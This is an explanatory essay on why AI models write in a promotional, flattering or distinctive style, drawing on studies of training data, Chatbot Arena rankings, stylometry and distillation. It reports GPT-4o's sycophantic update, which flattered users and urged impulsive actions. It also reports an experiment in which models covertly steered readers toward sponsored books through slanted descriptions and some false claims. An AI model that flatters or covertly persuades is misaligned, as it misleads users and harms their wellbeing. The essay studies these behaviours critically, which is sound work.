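The style has also changed. The word list that *LLM writing is shallow and superficial* (2025) reproduces from the guide includes "breathtaking", "must-see" and "stunning natural beauty". By October 2026 the editors had dropped the first two, shortened the third to "natural beauty", and added quieter words such as "featuring" and "commitment to". They say that older models like GPT-4 were more openly positive, while newer ones avoid plain superlatives such as "the best". They no longer consider promotional language one of the most common signs. OpenAI's rule against hyperbole and clichés could have contributed to the change in style, although the editors don't mention it. They may also have edited the list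 for unrelated reasons.

The resemblance to advertising is clearest in descriptions of places, cultural heritage and companies, and it was probably stronger in 2023 than it is now. People already write a lot of promotional text about these subjects, so a model may have learned the style from sources such as tourist boards' descriptions of towns.

### Marketing text in pre-training data

A base model can learn from plenty of marketing text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Common Crawl, a collection of more than 300 billion web pages that provides much of the text for most large models. The online marketplace ebay.com is among the sites that appear in it most often. The collection leaves out pages that require a login, which probably excludes a good deal of LinkedIn. The LinkedIn style that critics hear in the models must therefore have come largely from other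 sources, such as company blogs.

Developers filter this text before they use it, and filtering removes much of the selling. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format:

| Collection | Share of product pages |
|---|---|
| Original web collection | 11.5% |
| Mixture chosen to do well on two standard tests | 5.3% |
| After the FineWeb-Edu filter | 4.1% |
| After the DCLM-fasttext filter | 2.8% |

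The share of promotional writing could be higher or lower than the share of product pages. Some product pages only list measurements and prices, and other marketing text, such as travel blogs written to attract search traffic, isn't on product pages at all. The share also depends on how a developer collects pages. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) found considerably more promotional text in a general crawl of British websites than in a collection of pages that Reddit users had upvoted, presumably because people seldom upvote adverts.

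If a developer trained a model on ten trillion tokens, even the lowest figure in the table, 2.8%, would be 280 billion tokens of product pages, more than enough to learn the style. But a model that simply reproduced its data would write like a product page only about 3 to 12% of the time, and mostly when the subject was a product. The amount of marketing text therefore doesn't explain why a model would write this way in an article about a plant.

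Wikipedia's editors suggest an explanation that doesn't depend on adverts. Web pages generally describe famous people in positive, important-sounding terms, and specific facts about any one person are rare, so a model that favours likely wording will replace the specific fact with general praise. In their example, the inventor of the first train-coupling device becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". The editors add that RLHF then moves the prose closer to whatever most people find acceptable. On this account, the resemblance to advertising is partly a coincidence, because obituaries, speaker biographies and adverts all praise their subjects in vague terms. The editors offer no measurements to support this explanation.

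### Four trips to Hawaii

Chooi's appendix offers limited evidence of what final training adds. The four Llama models that answered the Broadway question also had to write the travel post about Hawaii, with "must-see attractions". After its line about search-engine optimisation, the newer base model wrote of a "vibrant culture, stunning landscapes, and unforgettable experiences". That model had no final training, so the advertising style must have come from pre-training.

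The older base model continued the assignment instead of writing a post, adding that the post should be well researched and include practical information and images. Its tuned version wrote a post promising "stunning natural beauty, rich cultural heritage, and unparalleled adventure" and inspiration for "your own dream trip". The first two of those phrases appear word for word in the Wikipedia editors' 2025 list. The newer tuned model titled its post "Island Magic: Unveiling the Hidden Gems of Hawaii" and described Honolulu's fish auction as "a true sensory experience".

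In the older pair, final training seems mainly to have taught the model to carry out the request, which was for promotional writing. In the newer pair, the tuned version's prose is slightly more elaborate, but both versions sound like brochures. One answer per model can't show much more, especially since almost any competent travel blogger would have used some of the same phrases.

The newer base model may also have picked up some of its brochure style from assistants' writing on the web. Its opening line about search-engine optimisation could come from instructions that website owners give freelance writers, but people also give chatbots similar instructions.

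The evidence that final training makes advertising language more common is suggestive but indirect. The words that Reinhart and colleagues traced to final training, such as "palpable" and "camaraderie", would suit a novel as well as a brochure. "Tapestry" is closer to the language of tourism, but their figure for it comes from GPT-4o, which can't be compared with its base version because that isn't public. Chooi's four models each wrote more than 220,000 words answering questions on many subjects, mostly unrelated to travel. Counting "vibrant", "renowned" and "nestled" in those answers would be a simple first test of whether final training spreads the brochure style to subjects where it doesn't belong.

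## Whether commercial aims change how a model writes

A resemblance to advertising is weak evidence of a commercial motive. The evidence is better when a company changed what it rewarded or what it told a model to do, and the writing changed too. Business aims could affect the prose through users' ratings, public rankings that help companies win customers, or instructions to promote a product. The leaked rules against preachiness suggest that companies hoped a friendlier tone would increase engagement, but the rules don't show that the models' writing changed.

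### The flattering GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of such models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators", which makes answers look better without improving them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

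OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out three days earlier and attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI had tried to make the default personality feel more intuitive, but the result was "overly supportive but disingenuous".

According to the second account, the feedback came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the update added a signal based on these buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

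Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3 and user feedback raises it by 0.4. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the combined effect is to lower the score by 0.16. If the weights become equal and nobody's opinion of flattery changes, the combined effect is to raise it by 0.05. With the penalty strength of 0.1 from the earlier examples, training would cut the odds of flattery to about a fifth in the first case and raise them by about 65% in the second.

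OpenAI's release tests didn't catch the problem, partly because none of them measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which the company gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions and usage with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and now says that was "the wrong call".

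Employees gave The New York Times a more commercial account of the same decision. varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes the newspaper's report that engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025), which summarises the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the model went too far in validating users and keeping them talking, but the company dismissed the warning after seeing the figures on return visits.

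User behaviour could therefore have influenced the model twice, first as a reward during training and then in choosing between finished versions. The second influence could favour flattery even if nobody rewarded it in training, because a version that happens to flatter more would win the test if flattered people return more often.

This is strong evidence that optimising for users' approval can make an assistant more flattering. OpenAI was admitting a mistake, and it reports that answers became more balanced when it restored the earlier version, so the update almost certainly caused the flattery. It is less clear which part of the update was responsible, because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it didn't publish a comparison that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

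The evidence that the motive was commercial is weaker. A nonprofit laboratory could also use thumbs-up ratings to find out whether its answers help people. Return visits are closer to a business target, but the evidence for their role comes from employees' recollections of one choice between versions.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Developers also compete for public votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The site hides the models' names until people have voted, then uses the votes to rank the models. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the ranking has "enormous sway" over the media and the AI industry. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to give voters whatever they like.

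They like long answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site separates this taste from the quality of the models. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, with one score for each AI model. "Style control" adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(s_A - s_B + w z), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

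Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, and $w$ measures how much voters favour length. Dividing by the total length makes $z$ a proportional difference, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The site estimates $w$ and all the scores together from the votes. If a model wins mostly when its answers are longer, the calculation attributes those wins to length and gives the model a lower score.

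The full version has similar terms for headings, bold type and lists, but length mattered most. When the site introduced the adjustment in 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The three researchers acknowledge that the adjustment can also be unfair to a model whose answers are longer because they explain more.

In April 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, which is more relevant to the critics' complaint. A Gemini model sorted the chatbots' side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers, defined as extremely enthusiastic, highly encouraging and very cheerful, beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers, defined as calm and factual, lost to every tone except the mildly negative. Even very negative answers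 narrowly beat them, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

A 64% preference is large compared with the 52.4% that Juzek and Ward found for overused words. If tone alone caused the preference, and a developer trained on it with a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of a very positive answer would grow about 300-fold at the optimum. But the cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways, or cheerfulness may have suited the prompts. Arena didn't rewrite the same answer in two tones, so its data can't separate these possibilities.

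The incentive to write at length has probably become weaker than the incentive to sound cheerful. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* implies that style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, was the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, since the site made an exception for its search ranking. Developers can still gain votes through enthusiasm under that adjustment. In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%, after finding only a weak relationship between accuracy and people's votes. It also defended rewarding style, arguing that good communication is part of a chatbot's job. Arena has a commercial interest of its own, because it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

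### Llama 4's two versions

Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 is the clearest example of what a developer might do to win votes. The announcement, which Willison reprints, advertised the Arena score of an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that users who tried the released model found it lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

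Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Arena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the model's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. When Arena controlled for style, the model dropped to fifth place. The standard version, which Arena added a few days later, ranked 32nd.

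Those ranks exaggerate the difference in quality, because many models had nearly equal scores. But the experimental version was still fifth after the adjustment, so length and formatting probably weren't its only advantages. Its tone may also have helped. When Arena controlled for sentiment and emoji, the experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 fell, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

Meta apparently made two assistants from the same pre-trained model, and the one it tuned for voters on a benchmark site was more effusive. This comparison comes close to testing the critics' claim about final training, but Meta hasn't published how it made the experimental version, and a system prompt could have added some of the emoji. Meta didn't break an explicit rule. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site allowed customised models and that Meta had labelled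 this one experimental.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the launch. They argue that a company can enter many versions and publish only the best score, which may be partly luck. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain from luck is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes come in. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by 11 points wins 51.6% of the time.

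That reply deals with luck, but private testing could affect style even if luck played no part. A company testing 27 versions can learn which manner voters actually prefer. The site says that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements", but voters who like cheerful answers would count a more cheerful manner as an improvement.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data. As the share rose from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, went from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Since some AI judges strongly favour bold type and lists, part of the gain could have come from formatting. (Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.)

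The Llama 4 case is good evidence that competition for votes can produce a chattier model, but Meta released the plainer one, so the case is weak evidence about the assistants people use. Goedecke lists a deliberate attempt to do well on Chatbot Arena as one of four possible origins of ChatGPT's punchy style, but offers no evidence that it is more likely than the others.

### Models told to sell books

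The best-controlled evidence comes from an experiment on sponsored recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to count as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others chatted with one of five models: GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (Google), DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) or Qwen3 (Alibaba).

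Participants were randomly assigned to one of five conditions. The last column shows what share of the books they named as promoted were actually sponsored, with people who noticed no bias counted as zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
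| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The models wrote very differently when the researchers told them to persuade. Three AI models checked every description for superlatives, intensifiers and emotional language that went beyond what the catalogue supported. Such language appeared 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in the others, so at most 4% of the others contained it. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average and 65 percentage points more likely to link the book to the reader's tastes. A few descriptions contained plainly false claims.

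When the researchers only placed sponsored books first, the wording hardly differed between those books and the others. But the set-up in this condition called for neutral language and the books' original descriptions. The result therefore shows that an assistant can display sponsored products without writing adverts for them, but not what a model would do if it knew who the sponsor was and had no instructions about wording.

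The advertising language came from the instructions given at the time of use. Each model had the same training in every condition, so training can't explain why its descriptions of sponsored books became much more enthusiastic. Training presumably gave the models the ability to write this way, but the same model could write both a flat description and a gushing one in a single conversation. The five models' persuasion rates didn't differ significantly, although two of the models are Chinese.

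Chats most often ended with a sponsored choice when the model attached warnings to the other books or described them in a perfunctory way, which Salvi and colleagues compare to "selective neglect". They found no clear link between superlatives and sales, perhaps because the model used superlatives for nearly every sponsored book, leaving little variation to measure. The researchers didn't vary these techniques separately, so the links may not be causal. But a company that wanted its assistant to sell things quietly might have it describe rival products blandly, and readers looking for promotional language would then miss the influence.

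This is the strongest available evidence for the claim that a company can make a model write like an advert, but it barely helps explain why ChatGPT calls a question insightful when it isn't selling anything.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Some assistants now carry adverts. OpenAI introduced them in February 2026 on ChatGPT's free plan and low-cost Go plan, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a last resort. Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) describes the first ones as sponsored links with small pictures at the bottom of the chat. OpenAI matched them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts the user had responded to.

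The advertising business has grown quickly, and by the end of August it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company confirmed that it was testing adverts that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request (Schoon, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, 2026).

OpenAI says that adverts don't influence the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply and another chooses the advert. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that the second system uses its own language model to interpret the conversation and nominate candidate adverts, then runs an auction. This arrangement is closer to the experiment's neutral placement than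 to its persuasion. Battelle is sceptical of OpenAI's pledges because the company reserved the right to add new formats and objectives.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an early outside study of the adverts, examines who sees them but not whether they affect the prose. To test OpenAI's claim, researchers could ask the same questions on plans with and without adverts, and compare how the answers describe advertisers' products and rival products. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest paying particular attention to warnings and faint praise.

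ChatGPT had no adverts when critics described its tone in 2025, so adverts can't have caused it. They could affect its tone in future, even if the system that serves adverts has no link to the one that writes answers. A company that earns money from adverts shown while users wait earns more when they send more prompts, and ending an answer with an offer of further help is an easy way to get another prompt. There is no published evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT with this in mind.

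### The cost of flattery

Flattery can also hurt a company's business, which gives it a financial as well as a moral reason to make its assistant less agreeable. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died, according to *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* in The Decoder. By December 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and ProPakistani reports that it had begun balancing engagement against safety.

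OpenAI did train against flattery. Its first response to the GPT-4o episode was a new system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm before it fully withdrew the update. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that a problem with a model's personality could stop a launch even if users liked the model. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several personalities. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affects the whole industry and that solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

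There is much less evidence that companies lose customers over flattery. Goedecke believes many users prefer Claude's style, but that is one writer's impression. In the only usage data that employees have described, people came back more often to the flattering version. OpenAI said it had overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which suggests that the effect might reverse after a few months, but the company hasn't published figures.

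Differences between OpenAI's own models are a better objection to a simple commercial explanation. In spring 2025, Goedecke found that the punchy style had become worse in GPT-4o, was less common in o1 and o3, and was absent from GPT-4.5. These models all came from one company with the same investors, so a general wish for growth can't explain the style, and the cause must lie in more specific choices about each model. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, business customers and developers who pay by usage, and some of these customers, such as a law firm that pays for contract summaries, have little use for compliments.

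The commercial explanation cannot be tested if both flattery and its removal count as evidence for it. Testing it requires specifying what the company measures and over what period. For example, a model chosen because people return the next day should flatter more than one chosen because they renew a subscription a year later. OpenAI could check this by giving separate groups of users different versions of one model for a year, then comparing the versions each measure would have picked.

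## Comparing assistants from different companies and countries

If an assistant's voice comes from the people who run its final training and from their employer's aims, assistants from different companies should sound different, and a voice should change when those aims change. If the voice comes from web text or from the job of answering strangers, assistants should sound much the same, because developers train on largely the same web and give their models the same job. Copying between developers complicates the comparison because it could also make assistants sound alike.

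The linguist Karolina Rudnicka compared ChatGPT with Gemini in Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*. Rudnicka took a public collection of hundreds of short texts about diabetes by the two assistants and applied Delta, a standard measure for working out who wrote a text. In its usual form, the distance between texts A and B is

$$\Delta(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |z_i(A) - z_i(B)|$$

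where $z_i(A)$ is how many standard deviations A's rate for the $i$-th common word lies above or below the average. If A uses "the" one standard deviation more than average and B one less, that word adds 2 to the sum. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts was 0.92 from the whole ChatGPT collection and 1.49 from the Gemini collection. For a tenth of the Gemini texts, the distances were 0.84 from Gemini and 1.45 from ChatGPT.

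Each sample was also part of the collection it matched, which made a match more likely. But the assistants' vocabulary also differed. Gemini wrote "high blood sugar" 158 times and "blood glucose levels" only once, while ChatGPT wrote "high blood sugar" 25 times. Rudnicka describes ChatGPT's style here as formal and clinical and Gemini's as more conversational. The comparison covers one medical topic, so it doesn't show that Gemini is more conversational in general.

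### Naming the developer from one text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five assistants: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right assistant for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers removed the punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of each answer, a classifier was still right 88.9% of the time, so much of the difference is in vocabulary. A classifier was right 91.8% of the time when another model had translated the answers into Chinese, so the differences can't be only in the choice of English words. Using only the first token of each answer, a classifier was right about 50% of the time. ChatGPT often opened with "Certainly", while Claude often referred to the text the user had supplied.

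A classifier can score high by combining thousands of small regularities that no reader would notice, so a high score doesn't mean the differences are large. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*, Sun and the other researchers were right only 60 to 70% of the time when they tried to tell just two models apart themselves. The assistants may therefore sound much more alike to most readers than the 97% score suggests.

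By late 2026, some models could identify which company's model wrote a text without training on examples. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds from 34 models by 11 developers. Each was asked who had written the text, with no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35.1% of those from the other eight developers. Fable tends to guess a big company when unsure, and its "OpenAI" answers were right only 39% of the time. This tendency inflates its score for the three big companies, but it can't explain how Fable told them apart.

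The three companies' assistants also keep their distinct styles in other languages. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98.2% of the op-eds they wrote in seven languages, including French, Hindi and Japanese, compared with 99.1% in English. The French op-eds should have been hard to tell apart if the web text in each language determined the assistants' style.

### Three companies in one region

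OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, and Google is about 40 miles away in Mountain View. Their assistants are the easiest to tell apart by style, which is the opposite of what we would expect if location determined style.

The most detailed counts of differences between assistants' writing styles come from Graphite, a marketing firm that sells search-engine optimisation. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compares 10,000 human articles with 90,000 on the same topics, 10,000 from each of nine versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Every model got the same prompt, which didn't ask it to imitate people or avoid known habits, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026). Graphite then looked for "tells", meaning words, phrases and sentence patterns that a model used much more often than people did. In its later analysis of Opus 5.5, the firm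 set the threshold at twice as often.

Desai and colleagues asked the AI models to give reasons for each answer, then collected the traits that came up much more often for one company than for the others.

| Assistant | Traits in Desai and colleagues' profiles | Phrasing that Druck found it overused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Hedges, points out gaps in the evidence, likes aphorisms | "rather than", "not simply" |
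| Claude | Dry wit, charity towards opposing views, quiet endings | "single most", "less like … and more like" |
| Gemini | Stacked adjectives, stock clichés, invented quotations | "absolutely", "highly", "furthermore" |

Both methods show that Gemini's writing is emphatic. In Druck's counts, Gemini used intensifiers 13 times as often as people, which makes it the closest of the three to advertising on that feature. Nobody has shown that this is connected to Google earning most of its money from adverts, and OpenAI's assistant hedges even though OpenAI also needs customers.

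Some of Druck's multiples are less impressive than they look. Claude Opus 5 used "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people, but two uses in the human articles and 210 in Claude's would give that figure. Druck also reports that 65% of tells belong to only one model family. With a threshold of two, a phrase that GPT uses 2.1 times as often as people and Claude 1.9 times as often would count as only GPT's. However, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with other measures, finding a small core of traits that AI writers share and a larger set that depends on the model.

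These results are strong evidence against the idea that location alone gives an assistant its style. They don't rule out a regional influence, because comparing three Californian companies can't reveal an influence they all share. The table also doesn't include warmth or praise, perhaps because the assistants in both studies were writing articles or stories.

### Changes between versions

The writing style of one company's models can also change within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Druck found about 3,700 tells in Astra's articles, slightly more than in Sol's, and only 45% of all the tells appeared in both models' articles. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

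Em dash use changed even more. In an earlier test, GPT-4.1 had used em dashes about three times as often as people, but Astra's rate was 88% below that of people writing before ChatGPT. Claude Opus 5, released in July, used them about as often as people did. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5, released two months later, uses them 99% less often. Neither San Francisco's English nor the web changed that much in two months, so Anthropic most likely trained the habit out on purpose, as OpenAI had already tried to do.

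Other changes look accidental. Astra used 11 notorious signs of AI writing, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than people did, but it used corrective phrasing such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often. OpenAI is very unlikely to have wanted that increase. If developers train against the habits that readers complain about, a model can still score well by using habits that readers haven't noticed yet.

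This also means that using fewer famous tells doesn't make a model's prose more human overall. Graphite scores models by how closely their word frequencies match people's, with zero meaning identical rates. Claude's score improved from 0.064 in Opus 5 to 0.052 in Opus 5.5. Graphite's update to *AI Tells* (2026) concludes that Claude's word choice is becoming more human while GPT's is becoming less so. The models have moved in opposite directions even though their makers are based in the same city and face the same complaints.

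Some of a company's style still persists from one version to the next. Desai and colleagues found that Fable correctly identified the exact version of a model released in 2026 for only one text in 1,792, but it usually named an older model from the same company. It also recognised Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's 97.3% of the time, even without Claude's usual em dashes.

Punctuation is a poor guide to culture. *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from* reports Keleher's informal test of how models space their dashes. GPT-5 wrote 87 em dashes without spaces and two with them, while GPT-5.5 wrote 13 of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Californian model, used only en dashes with spaces, which is the usual British style.

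### Where assistants converge

The argument that different assistants are alike is mostly about the content of their answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the best-known study to argue that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. It compares answers by cosine similarity, a score that approaches 1 as two texts get closer in meaning, and treats pairs above 0.8 as having converged.

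*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that two answers to the same question will be fairly similar whatever ideas they express. It collected pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20 to 32% of them also had similarity scores above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same prompt explains much of the similarity but apparently not all of it.

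A comparison with people avoids this problem, because people can answer the same prompts. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in 13 languages, using 23 open models from five families, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and the French company Mistral's models. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque, which many of the models handle badly. Some of the gap between models and people could come from length, because the models' answers were about four times as long and the researchers checked the effect of length only for repeated answers from one model.

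In one study, the developer's country made little difference to which sentences models ranked as most important. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had 18 models rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance. They compared each model's top fifth with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes, and subtracted the overlap that position and length alone would produce. Two readers agreed on 4% more of their sentences than that baseline, and a typical pair of models agreed on 9.3% more. The figure was 9.5% for pairs from different countries and 9.0% for pairs from the same country. If national culture shaped these choices, pairs from the same country should agree more.

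Agreement has also grown, from 5.6% for pairs of models from 2024 to 17.8% for pairs from 2026. The newer models are more capable, so the study can't separate capability from release date as explanations.

All of this is consistent with the evidence that assistants have distinct styles, because Qiu and colleagues found that current models differ mostly in how their answers open and close. For example, two assistants can recommend the same three museums, though only one starts with "Great question!" The final-training explanation predicts this kind of difference.

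Models differ more, even in content, when they are given no task. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave models almost no prompt, and a classifier could identify the model family from a single output 80.4% of the time. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and DeepSeek, unlike the other families, wrote hardly any fiction or other creative text. The exam questions may come from textbooks in Qwen's training data, so a developer's choice of data can affect a model's output long before anyone rates its answers.

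### Learning a rival's style

Sun and colleagues ran two experiments to separate the effects of the base model from those of its final training. In the first, they trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues from ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on answers from the Llama assistant and another on answers from the Gemma assistant. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

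Different base models became nearly indistinguishable after the same supervised fine-tuning, while copies of a single model were easy to tell apart once they had been fine-tuned differently. Both results are what we would expect if final training sets an assistant's voice. Pre-training also produces differences, since a classifier could identify which of four base models had written a text 87.3% of the time, but fine-tuning on the same dialogues removed most of them. The models were small, and the classifier could pick up any difference between texts, not just warmth. Even so, no other experiment on overall style tests the claim as directly.

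The same result shows how easily one company's style can pass to another, and this seems to have happened on a large scale. Desai and colleagues compare their findings with reports of distillation from Anthropic and US government agencies. Anthropic reported that the Chinese company Moonshot ran a campaign to copy Claude between May and July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Fable attributed nearly all of its texts to Claude. Fable did the same with texts from GLM-5.3, which Zhipu, another Chinese company, released in August after a reported campaign of its own. Texts from the newest Alibaba and MiniMax models read like GPT's, as do those from xAI's Grok 4.7. Elon Musk has testified that xAI, his company, "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

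| Model | Developer | Released | Fable named the right developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral (France) | December 2025 | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2025 | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Alibaba (China) | April 2026 | 89.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2026 | 0% |
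| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | September 2026 | 14.7% |

Fable may simply have named a famous company because it had no information about the newest models. Desai and colleagues therefore measured style separately, with a version of Delta that covers 150 common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length. On this scale, two random halves of one model's texts are about 0.2 apart. The newest Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models and Qwen3.8 Max were only 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, while the same companies' earlier models were at least 0.27 away. Kimi K3 was almost as close to a Claude model as two halves of one model's texts are to each other.

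Recent models from many companies have also come to write the same dense prose, which could explain some of this resemblance. When the researchers adjusted for density, Kimi K3's move towards Claude shrank to 48% of its original size and GLM-5.3's to 71%, while the moves towards GPT hardly changed.

Distillation can clearly pass on a model's style, but it doesn't have to. Anthropic said that Alibaba had distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, yet Fable still recognised Qwen3.6 27B as Alibaba's. Alibaba may have mostly copied how Claude handles code, or the smaller model may have been trained on less of the copied data. Anthropic also competes with Alibaba, so it has an interest in the matter.

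If these reports are right, the resemblance between Chinese and American assistants is only weak evidence that their writing style comes from web text, the job of an assistant, or tastes their developers share.

### Chinese and European assistants

The older models in the table are more useful for separating the effects of a Californian origin from those of copying, because their prose was still distinctive. Lambert noticed the same chatty style in DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5 in 2025, but Fable could identify a Qwen model from July of that year 80% of the time. These findings are compatible, since a model may share GPT-5's chattiness and differ from it in other ways. These models may also have learned from American ones to a lesser degree. In early 2025, Sun and colleagues found that DeepSeek was slightly harder to distinguish from ChatGPT than Claude, Gemini or Grok were, though a classifier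 still told the two apart 97.2% of the time.

Mistral is probably the best candidate for an independent comparison. Besides Fable's 91.8%, *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) found that Mistral's style, like Claude's, stayed consistent across different political statements, while Gemini's varied more. In Davey and colleagues' study, Mistral's models also gave more varied answers than most. The researchers suspect that Mistral steers its models less heavily in final training, but they didn't test this. None of these results shows whether Mistral's assistants are less warm than ChatGPT. Nayeem and Rafiei found that Mistral's assistants default to American spelling and phrasing, so their style isn't independent in every respect.

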